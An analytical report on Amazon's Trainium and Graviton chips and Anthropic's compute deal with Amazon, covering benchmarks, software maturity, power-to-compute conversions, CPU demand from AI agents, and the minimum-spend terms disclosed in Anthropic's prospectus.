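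Arithmetic speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how good a chip is for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes a newer Epoch AI measure that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

### Trainium3SR

Amazon's newest product, Trainium3SR, is aimed at the decode phase. Amazon introduced it on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes it as a system that pairs the existing Trainium3 with a second chip, not as a new version of Trainium3. The second chip has a large amount of SRAM, which is fast memory built into the chip itself. Trainium3 does the prefill and the SRAM chip does the decoding.

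According to LeMagIT, the new memory is 58 times as fast as the old, but output speed rises only about fivefold. Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chips, according to Dotson (2026) in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*. At one byte per parameter, even 400 tokens a second requires reading 22 TB from memory each second. That is the full bandwidth of four or five Trainium3 chips, so Amazon must already be spreading the model over several chips for each user.

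But SRAM takes up much more space per byte than HBM. A Trainium3 chip has about a quarter of a gigabyte of on-chip working memory, so holding the 50 GB in the example above would take nearly 200 chips. The new chip presumably has much more, but a provider will still need a lot of hardware per model. Trainium3SR is likely to suit customers who will pay extra for speed, but probably won't replace ordinary Trainium3 for most work. Amazon is offering it only as a limited preview for now.

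### The software

A chip is only useful if developers can program it. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and Nvidia's CUDA software runs their models on the company's GPUs. Developers have built their tools around CUDA for well over a decade. Amazon's equivalent for Trainium, Neuron, includes a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, and the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which engineers use to write kernels by hand. A kernel is a short program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and engineers write their own when the compiler's version is too slow.

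This takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. To multiply two matrices in Trainium3's fast 8-bit mode, for example, a programmer has to pack together sets of four values that would normally be 128 places apart, and put the scale factors in particular parts of the on-chip memory. New hardware features can also require new code. Trainium3 has an instruction that computes exponentials four times as fast as the scalar engine does, which speeds up part of attention, the calculation in which a model weighs up the earlier tokens. An old kernel that uses the scalar engine doesn't benefit until someone rewrites it.

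Software was long Trainium's main weakness. Chen and Patel (2026) say in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, SemiAnalysis's October review, that Trainium was historically good for inference but not for research training. The design of a model being served changes slowly, so engineers have time to tune the code for it. Researchers try many designs and need software that can run all of them. The old version of PyTorch for Trainium recorded a program's operations first and compiled them together, instead of executing the program line by line as PyTorch users expect, and developers had to add special markers throughout their code. PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips did not work with it either.

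Amazon has since written a new version, TorchNeuron, that runs PyTorch in the normal way. In theory, a developer can now move most programs from a GPU to Trainium by changing one word, from "cuda" to "neuron". Chen and Patel used it on Trainium3 machines for a couple of weeks and liked it, despite a few bugs. They rated Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, well above those of Nvidia and AMD. But they judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

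In November, Chen and colleagues wrote that software had been a huge challenge for Trainium but no longer was. This and the October assessment seem unlikely to both be true of all uses. The November article was about inference, which was already Trainium's strength, so the October assessment is probably the better guide for researchers who want to train new models.

Anthropic is less exposed to these problems than most customers because its own engineers write Trainium kernels. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses both Trainium2 and Trainium3 to run inference for its customers and to produce "RL rollouts". Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which then reinforces the attempts that went well. Producing them is part of training, but the chip does the same work as it does for inference.

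### How it compares with Nvidia on cost

The best outside evidence on Trainium's cost is a pair of SemiAnalysis benchmarks from November 2026. The first, AgentX, replays real coding-agent sessions on a server and measures how many tokens the server processes per dollar. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the original data came from 393 sessions shared by Claude Code users. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, and in about 44 percent of sessions the main agent started helper agents. The server ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model, in a 4-bit format.

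SemiAnalysis compared the systems at equal speeds for the user, because a provider can lower its costs by serving more people more slowly. It used a speed that about 90 percent of users would reach or exceed. It estimated that a large cloud company pays $1.05 an hour to own and run a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for Nvidia's GB300. The last column below shows performance per dollar with this cost difference removed.

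| Tokens per second, each user | Trainium3's performance per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied work per chip (GB300 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

So a Trainium3 chip did about as much work as a GB300 chip, and nearly all of its advantage came from costing less than half as much. This is why EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports only a small lead, which matches the best figure in the last column.

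Matching a GB300 chip is still an achievement. Amazon only says that an UltraServer of up to 144 Trainium3 chips can match or exceed Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs, which suggests that a single Trainium3 is a good deal weaker on paper. SemiAnalysis credits the result to the way Amazon spread the model's experts over many chips. Chen and colleagues argue that the chip's design also helps, and their second benchmark, UBenchX, supports this. It measures one property of the chip at a time, such as on-chip memory delay or link speed, and compares each result with a prediction from first principles. They found that, unlike Nvidia's GPUs, Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it reads data in small pieces.

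Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At the 90th percentile, the first token took 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 seconds on the GB300, according to EconoTimes. At 250 tokens a second, a typical answer of 444 tokens takes less than two seconds to write, so in slow cases the user would wait longer for the first token than for the rest of the answer. An agent that makes a hundred requests in a row could lose several minutes this way. Chen and colleagues still found Trainium3 very competitive on the total time per request, though they agreed that the first token needs to arrive sooner.

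The result calls for caution because Amazon submitted the Trainium3 figures itself, and Annapurna's engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate its experiments on the chip. SemiAnalysis also calls the figures a preview that may change. They cover only one model and one kind of work, and they don't cover Trainium2, which made up all the Trainium capacity that Anthropic reported using in April.

The comparison also depends on Amazon's costs, but Anthropic rents the chips from Amazon, so the prices in its contract determine its own saving. If Amazon charged twice its costs for Trainium3 and only slightly more than its costs for Nvidia's chips, Amazon would keep most of the advantage.

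The GB300 is also no longer Nvidia's best product. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 did the same work for less money than every other accelerator they compared, at every speed, except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia's own figures on the same SemiAnalysis site, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Nvidia has an interest in reporting a large lead, but even a much smaller one would leave Trainium3 behind until Trainium4 arrives. Google's TPU, which Anthropic can also use to run Claude, is another serious rival. According to Faisal, SemiAnalysis found that a dollar buys 1.2 to 2.5 times as much work on TPUs or Trainium as on Nvidia's GPUs.

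Amazon's claims are harder to check. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that its chips offer high performance at "significantly lower cost". At the launch of Trainium3, Amazon said that six customers, including Anthropic, were cutting their training costs by up to 50 percent "compared to alternatives". It did not name the alternatives, and "up to" means that perhaps only one of the six saved that much. SemiAnalysis measured close to double the performance per dollar, which is equivalent to halving the cost, but it tested inference, so its result does not confirm Amazon's claim about training. Many customers probably save less than half on training, because the chips' 16-bit arithmetic has improved slowly and their software is less mature.

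### What Anthropic contributes to the design

In its April announcement, Amazon wrote that Anthropic gives Annapurna direct feedback from training Claude, and that engineers at the two companies talk almost daily. Their discussions range from low-level optimization to "high-level architectural decisions for next-generation chips".

Chip designers must divide limited space and power between arithmetic, memory and links years before a chip goes on sale, and the right division depends on what models will look like by then. Anthropic knows which number formats work for Claude, how long its users' conversations are and which operations delay the rest of the chip. This knowledge can help Annapurna avoid building features that nobody will use. Trainium3 has faster 8-bit arithmetic and more memory, but no improvement at 16 bits. That design makes most sense if the largest customers had already said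 they could work in 8 bits, but this is a guess, because Amazon's announcement doesn't attribute any feature to Anthropic.

Chips take so long to develop that advice Anthropic gave in April 2026 probably came too late to change much about Trainium4, which Amazon plans to launch in the second half of 2027. It would mostly affect later generations, on which Anthropic has only an option. In the meantime, the closer contact helps with software, because Anthropic's engineers can report a slow operation and get an explanation from the people who designed the hardware.

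Amazon says these improvements also benefit other AWS customers, which will include OpenAI from 2027. Annapurna now has more reason to design for a broad market. According to Xie and colleagues, Amazon moved it out of AWS in December 2025 into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy, and it now plans to sell chips to outside buyers. Anthropic does keep to itself its own Trainium code and its experience of running large models on the chips. Neither is much use on other hardware, since a kernel written in NKI will not run on a GPU or a TPU.

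## How much computing are 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of CPU cores?

Gigawatts measure power, and the same amount of power can run very different amounts of computing. Converting the 5 GW in the April agreement into computing requires knowing which equipment the figure covers, how much power each chip uses and how fast each chip is. Amazon has published the speeds. The other two have to come from outside estimates, which give the right order of magnitude but can disagree by a third or more.

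### What a gigawatt can include

An accelerator uses only part of the power in a data centre. Its server also contains CPUs, memory and network cards, the servers need switches and storage to work together, and the building needs cooling. Some power is also lost as heat in transformers and cables. How many Trainium2 chips fit in 1 GW depends on how much of this the figure includes:

| What the gigawatt covers | Watts per Trainium2 chip | Chips in 1 GW |
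| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips alone | 500 | 2.0 million |
| Racks of servers | 750 | 1.33 million |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 871 | 1.15 million |
| The whole facility, with cooling and losses | 1,045 | 0.96 million |

The first two rows use estimates from *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) that a Trainium2 chip draws about 500 watts and a rack of 32 chips about 24 kilowatts. The third row comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the last adds the 20 percent that Epoch AI assumes for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site. That allowance is for peak demand, because a site needs enough power for the hottest day of the year. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen expected only 10 to 15 percent in northern Indiana, which would leave room for up to 9 percent more chips.

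The April announcements don't specify whether the 5 GW refers to the chips alone, all IT equipment or the whole facility. Epoch AI found the same ambiguity in OpenAI's figures and gave a 90 percent chance that they referred to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote capacity that way. This is only indirect evidence about Amazon. But "chips alone" seems unlikely, because 5 GW of bare Trainium2 chips would need data centres with more than 10 GW of power, nearly as much as New York City uses at its peak. IT power and whole-facility power differ by a fifth.

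### From power to chips and arithmetic

For 1 GW of Trainium2, on the whole-facility reading, the conversion goes as follows:

1. Divide 1,000 megawatts by 1.2 to remove cooling and losses. This leaves 833 megawatts for computing equipment.
2. Divide that by 871 watts, the power of one chip with its share of the servers and network. The result is about 957,000 chips.
3. Multiply by each chip's peak 8-bit speed of 1.3 petaflops. The total is about 1,240 exaflops, or 1,240 billion billion operations a second.

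If the gigawatt means IT power, the first step drops out and the total is about 1,490 exaflops.

Trainium3's power use is harder to estimate because Amazon has not published it. The best figure comes from Epoch AI's projection that the last 14 buildings at New Carlisle will have 888 megawatts of IT power for Trainium3 chips with the combined computing power of 928,000 Nvidia H100s. Given Trainium3's speed, that would take about 730,000 chips, or roughly 1,220 watts per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment.

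Two other sources imply very different power figures for Trainium3. Before the chip's release, AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman said it would exceed 1,000 watts, according to Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*. Epoch AI's usual allowance for servers and networking would raise that to about 1,740 watts. Patel and colleagues wrote in their study of Trainium3 that Amazon had doubled the 8-bit speed within the same power budget, which would imply about 870 watts. But they may have meant only the arithmetic units, and Trainium3 also uses power for more memory and faster links, so the true figure is probably well above 870 watts.

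The low end of each main estimate below assumes that the 5 gigawatts covers the whole facility, and the high end assumes that it covers only the IT equipment. The wider range also includes uncertainty about power per chip, using Epoch AI's error range for Trainium2 and the lowest and highest figures for Trainium3.

| Capacity | Chips | Peak 8-bit speed (exaflops) | Wider range (exaflops) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
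| 1 GW of Trainium2 | 0.96–1.15 million | 1,240–1,490 | 1,060–1,790 |
| 1 GW of Trainium3 | 0.68–0.82 million | 1,720–2,060 | 1,200–2,900 |
| 5 GW of Trainium2 | 4.8–5.7 million | 6,200–7,500 | 5,300–8,900 |
| 5 GW of Trainium3 | 3.4–4.1 million | 8,600–10,300 | 6,000–14,500 |

On the main estimates, a gigawatt of Trainium3 does about 40 percent more 8-bit arithmetic than a gigawatt of Trainium2, with fewer chips. Amazon advertised a far larger gain in efficiency, of fourfold. If a Trainium3 chip and its share of the other equipment need 1,740 watts, there is no gain.

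The comparison also depends on the kind of work. Trainium3 chips are no faster than Trainium2 chips at 16-bit arithmetic, and a gigawatt powers fewer of them, so a gigawatt of Trainium3 does about 28 percent less of this arithmetic than a gigawatt of Trainium2. But it provides about 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

The 5 GW will probably include several chip generations, and much of it may be Trainium4 or later. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much power those chips will need. For example, if Trainium4 met Amazon's target of three times Trainium3's 8-bit speed but drew twice the power, each gigawatt would do 1.5 times as much 8-bit work as a gigawatt of Trainium3.

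### Does the method give the right number of chips?

The New Carlisle campus, which had about 500,000 chips at launch, allows only a weak check of the figure of 871 watts per chip. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the seven buildings then running at 398 megawatts, and dividing that by 871 watts gives 457,000 chips, about 9 percent too few. The check is weak because Epoch AI derived the 871 watts from its own data-centre estimates, so the two power figures are not independent.

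A fairer test uses the 2024 study by Patel and colleagues, which put the same seven buildings at 65 megawatts of IT power each, or 455 megawatts in total. With that figure, the method gives about 522,000 chips, which is slightly too many. For a gigawatt of facility power, it gives 957,000 chips. That is close to Ron Diamant's figures for Project Rainier, which imply about a million Trainium2 chips in roughly a gigawatt.

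The method is less accurate for the larger campus. Sixteen buildings of 65 megawatts would hold almost 1.2 million chips, but SemiAnalysis expected just under a million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's largest campus, presumably New Carlisle. Other hardware may explain the difference, since Patel and his co-authors expected the site to house ordinary CPU servers and Nvidia chips as well. The method seems accurate to within about 20 percent when the power figure is right. Epoch AI cautions that one in five of its estimates of a site's IT power may be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

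By the same arithmetic, the million or so Trainium2 chips that Anthropic had in April need about 0.9 GW of IT power, or slightly more than 1 GW with cooling. If the 5 GW includes these chips, which were already in use, the agreement adds at most about 4 GW of new capacity rather than 5.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips from all its suppliers at the end of 2025, a few months before it signed the commitment. By the main estimates above, 5 GW would be the equivalent of 3.1 million H100s if it were all Trainium2 and up to 5.2 million if it were all Trainium3, or roughly three to four times as much as Anthropic had then.

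### Why one company's gigawatt is not another's

AI companies now announce most of their computing deals in gigawatts, which makes it tempting to rank them by that figure. But chips differ a good deal in how much arithmetic they do per watt. These figures follow from Epoch AI's estimates and use peak 8-bit speed:

| Chip | H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 690 |
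| Trainium2 | 750 |
| Google TPUs (v5 and later) | 1,010 |
| Trainium3 | 1,040 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,210 |

A gigawatt of GB200s can therefore do about 60 percent more arithmetic in theory than a gigawatt of Trainium2. Trainium3 closes most of the gap, though Nvidia has since released newer chips. This comparison leaves out memory, which matters for serving users.

The ranking of the largest AI sites shows the same effect. New Carlisle has the most power of any AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest by computing capacity.

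### How long would it take to train a frontier model?

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it takes. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, but labels that estimate speculative, so Grok 4 is the better basis for comparison.

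No cluster runs at its peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. According to Amazon's own figures, reported by Patel and colleagues, Trainium3 with standard PyTorch software reaches 43 percent utilisation on ordinary models and 20 to 30 percent on mixtures of experts. Hand-written kernels raise these to about 60 percent and more than 40 percent. Anthropic writes its own kernels, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption.

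On 1 GW of Trainium2, counting the whole facility, a run of Grok 4's size would then take:

5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ (1.24 × 10²¹ per second × 0.4) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

The result varies with the utilisation, the chip and the number format:

| Utilisation | Trainium2, 8-bit | Trainium3, 8-bit | Trainium2, 16-bit | Trainium3, 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 23 days | 17 days | 45 days | 63 days |
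| 40 percent | 12 days | 8 days | 23 days | 32 days |
| 60 percent | 8 days | 6 days | 15 days | 21 days |

The 8-bit columns are somewhat optimistic because Amazon's utilisation figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, and a chip that calculates faster without getting its data faster will be idle for more of its time. A real run would also mix formats. For Trainium2, two to four weeks is probably a better estimate than 12 days.

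Grok 4 is also no longer recent. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs have kept that pace since Grok 4's release in July 2025, one finishing in December 2026 would need about ten times as much computation as Grok 4 did. At 40 percent utilisation and 8-bit speed, that run would take nearly four months on 1 GW of Trainium2 and about 17 days on 5 GW of Trainium3.

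The saving matters because companies cannot keep lengthening their training runs forever. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. It suggests that if runs stop getting longer, growth after 2027 could slow unless developers train on more chips.

These times are for a cluster doing nothing else, which would be unusual. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, and that in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released. If Anthropic works similarly, a single final run would get well under half of the 5 GW. A run using several gigawatts would also have to span several sites, and sending data between them would add delays.

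### Compared with cities and other AI sites

If 5 GW is the power of whole facilities, it is a little under half of New York City's peak demand of 11 GW and about 70 percent of New Zealand's, which Epoch AI puts at 7 GW. It is also about a sixth of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates in the same analysis would be needed to run and cool all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold as of 2025.

Those comparisons use peak figures. Actual consumption would be lower, because data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. For a 5 GW fleet, that is 3 to 4 GW, or 26 to 35 terawatt-hours a year. San Diego averages about 0.8 GW, so the fleet would use as much electricity as four or five cities of that size, or as roughly 2.4 to 3.2 million average American homes. If the companies meant IT power, the fleet's consumption would be about a fifth higher.

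No single AI site comes close to 5 GW. Epoch AI lists the three largest in November 2026 by IT power:

| Site | IT power now | Share of 5 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 21 percent |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 19 percent |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 16 percent |

The last column assumes that the 5 GW is also IT power. If it includes cooling, the full 5 GW equals about four New Carlisles instead of nearly five. Either way, it exceeds the three sites combined. Even the largest site planned for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have less than 2.3 GW.

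### What are the Graviton cores for?

A Trainium chip is very good at multiplying matrices but cannot run a web browser, a database or a company's software tests, which need CPUs. Amazon's newest Graviton CPU, Graviton5, has 192 cores, twice as many as Graviton4, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026). AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) announced its release on 10 June, seven weeks after the Anthropic deal. Amazon says servers with the new chip are up to 25 percent faster than the previous generation.

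"Tens of millions" of cores must mean at least 20 million, which would take about 104,000 Graviton5 chips or 208,000 Graviton4 chips. Amazon's announcement said only that Anthropic already used Trainium and Graviton across "a broad range of generative AI workloads", but companies like Anthropic generally use CPUs for four things.

The most visible use of the CPU cores is running agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. A coding agent works in a loop. The model, which runs on an accelerator, writes a command, such as one to run a program's tests. A CPU executes the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Each agent needs its own environment so that one user's code cannot read another user's files. If each environment had two cores to itself, 20 million cores could run 10 million agents at once.

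A provider may run code that nobody has read alongside other customers' code on the same machine, so isolation between customers matters. With Graviton5, Amazon introduced what InfoQ describes as the first formally verified isolation between virtual machines in a commercial cloud. Amazon's engineers proved mathematically that the program separating customers behaves as they specified. This isolation does not stop an agent from damaging files inside its own environment.

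CPUs do similar work during training. In reinforcement learning, software scores each of the model's many attempts at a task. For a coding task, it may create a fresh copy of a project for every attempt, apply the model's changes and run the tests. If the tests are slow and there are too few CPUs, the much more expensive accelerators have to wait for the scores.

The other two uses are less visible. Before training, CPUs extract text from web pages, remove duplicates and split the text into tokens. While the accelerators are working, CPUs feed them data, start their programs and queue users' requests. Amazon advertises Graviton5 partly for its ability to "keep accelerators moving".

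This last use makes the Graviton figure hard to interpret, because some of those CPUs are inside the Trainium servers. According to Patel and colleagues, the largest Trainium3 UltraServer has 36 Graviton4 chips for its 144 Trainium3 chips, or 24 CPU cores per Trainium3 chip. A gigawatt of these servers would contain about 16 million Graviton cores, and 5 GW about 82 million. So the "tens of millions" of cores could all be inside the Trainium servers, with no additional cores for running agents.

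That is probably only part of the explanation. Trainium2 servers use Intel CPUs, and Patel and his co-authors expected most of the Trainium3 chips that Amazon installed in 2026 to go into a smaller, air-cooled machine with separate trays for its CPUs. Amazon also listed the Graviton cores alongside Trainium as a separate product, which would be an odd way to describe a server component, but the April announcements are consistent with either reading.

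### Why agents raised demand for CPUs in 2026

For the first few years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI companies worried mainly about getting enough GPUs. A chatbot needs little CPU work because accelerators such as GPUs do nearly all the computing for its answers, but an agent may spend much of its time waiting for tools. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* cites a November 2025 paper, *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, which found that CPU processing could account for up to 90.6 percent of an agent's total running time.

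In a case that extreme, doubling the speed of the accelerators would shorten the task by less than 5 percent, while doubling the speed of the CPU work would shorten it by 45 percent. But 90.6 percent is a maximum, and many agents spend far longer running the model than waiting for tools. Adding CPU cores mostly lets a provider run more tools at the same time, and doesn't necessarily make a slow tool faster.

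Server CPUs were in short supply in 2026. Futurum Group, a market research firm, reports that Intel and AMD had effectively sold out of server processors with many cores, and attributes the surge in demand to agents and reinforcement learning. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) argues that customers need entire new racks of CPU servers beside their GPUs, not just a few more CPUs in each GPU server. AMD sells those CPUs, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

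Quartz reports that rising memory prices also deepened the backlog, because customers panic-bought CPUs before the cost of a complete server rose further. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was short of manufacturing capacity too, and its chairman acknowledged that it could make only about a third of what its biggest customers wanted. Buying Graviton does not avoid that problem, because TSMC makes both Graviton5 and Trainium3 with 3-nanometre technology.

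The most convincing sign of demand from agents is that Meta placed an order similar to Anthropic's. Amazon says Meta has committed to tens of millions of Graviton cores for its work on agents. These orders are better evidence than a supplier's forecast because both companies build large models and presumably know their own needs.

Even so, the number of Graviton cores in Anthropic's deal looks small next to some of those forecasts. Futurum expects AI clusters to move back toward one CPU for every GPU. By the main estimate above, five gigawatts of Trainium3 would contain at least 3.4 million accelerators. With 20 million cores, there would be only one Graviton5 chip for every 33 accelerators, and with 90 million, one for every seven. Either Anthropic expects to need far fewer CPUs than Futurum's ratio implies, or it plans to get many of them elsewhere.

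The April announcements leave out most of the details needed to answer this, including the exact number of cores, the Graviton generation and the delivery schedule. It is also unclear whether the 5 GW includes power for separate Graviton servers. If it does, every rack of CPUs that Anthropic adds for its agents leaves less power for Trainium.

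## What must Anthropic pay, and what must Amazon deliver?

Anthropic's April announcement gave only a round figure for its spending. The company disclosed firmer terms six months later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Those terms come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and the amended versions (S-1/A) of 2 and 10 November.

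### The minimum payment

Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. The minimum applies "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, which is called a true-up. For example, if it had bought only $90 billion of services by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion and get no computing in return.

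Zinner adds that the true-up has adjustments and exceptions, but does not list them. They could matter a good deal. For example, it would be natural to include a reduction for capacity that Amazon delivers late. It is also unclear how often the companies settle up. If they settle only once, in 2036, Anthropic can make up for a slow year with a busy one, whereas under yearly settlement a single bad year costs it money straight away.

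Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from the 2 November amendment that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach (a serious violation of the contract) and fails to fix it. Lower demand for Claude or a better chip from a competitor would not be grounds for cancelling.

The minimum is set in dollars, not in chips or power. If computing gets cheaper over the ten years, Anthropic will get more of it for the same $110 billion, but it cannot spend less. The April commitment was to AWS technologies in general, so Anthropic can presumably meet part of the minimum by buying Graviton servers, storage and other services.

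### What Amazon must deliver

Much less is public about what Amazon must deliver. The April announcements guaranteed no minimum capacity, and the prospectus added neither a minimum nor a delivery timetable that outsiders can check. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic published with the prospectus. The list includes financing agreements with AWS but no cloud contract with Amazon.

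The financing agreements show that some of Amazon's money depends on capacity. Up to $15 billion of Amazon's investment under the April deal remains, and Zinner reports that it becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets "compute-capacity milestones" under the two companies' commercial agreements. In April the companies described these only as commercial milestones. Anthropic blacked out the number of capacity units for each milestone. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material to investors.

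Without those numbers, it is hard to tell which company the milestones put pressure on. If they are based on the capacity Amazon has delivered, a late data centre would delay Amazon's investment as well as Anthropic's chips. But they could be based on the capacity Anthropic has ordered, and then the investment would reward Anthropic for buying more.

Another gap is what happens if Amazon delivers too little. The phrase "regardless of actual usage" covers chips that Anthropic receives but doesn't use, not chips that never arrive. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but Sean mentions no such right in the Amazon contract. If there is none, Anthropic would have to rely on the unlisted exceptions to the true-up or argue that the shortfall is a material breach, which would be hard to argue if Amazon only promised "up to" 5 GW.

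According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic also warned investors that if suppliers that borrow to buy chips and build lose their financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Amazon is less exposed to this risk than most suppliers because its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. However, Amazon (2026) reports that it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment.

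### How much capacity the minimum buys

Spread evenly, $110 billion over ten years is $11 billion a year. How much of the 5 GW this would pay for depends on the yearly price per gigawatt. The price Amazon charges Anthropic is secret, but other figures give a range.

SpaceX's price is the easiest to calculate. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts of Nvidia chips at a data centre in Memphis:

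$1.25 billion × 12 months ÷ 0.3 GW = $50 billion per gigawatt per year

At that price, $11 billion would buy only 0.22 GW. But Anthropic needed this capacity within weeks, and either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic wrote in the S-1/A that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so $50 billion per gigawatt is best treated as an upper limit.

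A better guide is what Trainium costs Amazon. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour per Trainium3 chip, and with 0.68 million chips to a gigawatt, the lower of the two main estimates:

$1.05 × 8,760 hours × 0.68 million chips ≈ $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year

The higher estimate, 0.82 million chips, gives $7.5 billion. Amazon also wants a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39 percent. The middle row below applies that margin to Anthropic, but only as an illustration, since a customer this large probably gets a discount.

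| Price assumed | Per gigawatt per year | What $11 billion buys | Share of 5 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainium3 at cost | $6.3–7.5 billion | 1.5–1.8 GW | 29–35 percent |
| Trainium3 with AWS's average margin | $10.2–12.3 billion | 0.9–1.1 GW | 18–22 percent |
| SpaceX's price for Nvidia chips | $50 billion | 0.2 GW | 4 percent |

The minimum therefore pays for roughly 1 to 2 GW of Trainium3 for ten years. OpenAI's deal with Amazon offers a rough check. GeekWire's *Amazon Invests Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic's $100 billion cloud commitment as identical to one OpenAI made two months earlier, and OpenAI's covers about 2 GW of Trainium. If OpenAI's money pays for little besides those 2 GW, Anthropic would get 2.2 GW for $110 billion at the same rate. That is also less than half of 5 GW, though I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure because the two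 contracts may differ in length and in what else they include.

Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion and Amazon will supply up to 5 GW, but none of the disclosed terms links the two figures. Anthropic could meet its minimum with 1 or 2 GW and never take the rest. It could also want all 5 GW, which would cost Amazon $31 billion to $38 billion a year to run, before any profit. If Anthropic paid only that much, $110 billion would cover three and a half years at most.

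The minimum is probably lower than what Anthropic expects to spend. Anthropic was due to have about 2 GW of Trainium by the end of 2026, including the chips it was already using in April. If Amazon keeps to that schedule and Anthropic keeps the chips in use, Anthropic's spending could come close to the minimum without further expansion. This is less certain later in the contract, because Amazon may charge less for chips as they age.

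### Can Anthropic afford a fixed bill?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, objects that Anthropic owes fixed sums for years while many of its customers can leave. Kahn cites figures from the prospectus, which show that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

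The third quarter showed how quickly costs can catch up:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue also grew by $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. He argues that if demand for Claude Code and the other products is nearing saturation, Anthropic could struggle to pay for what it has ordered.

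The Amazon minimum of $11 billion a year would be manageable alone, at about 16 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But the full minimum is only about an eighth of what Anthropic has promised all its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it doesn't include staff costs.

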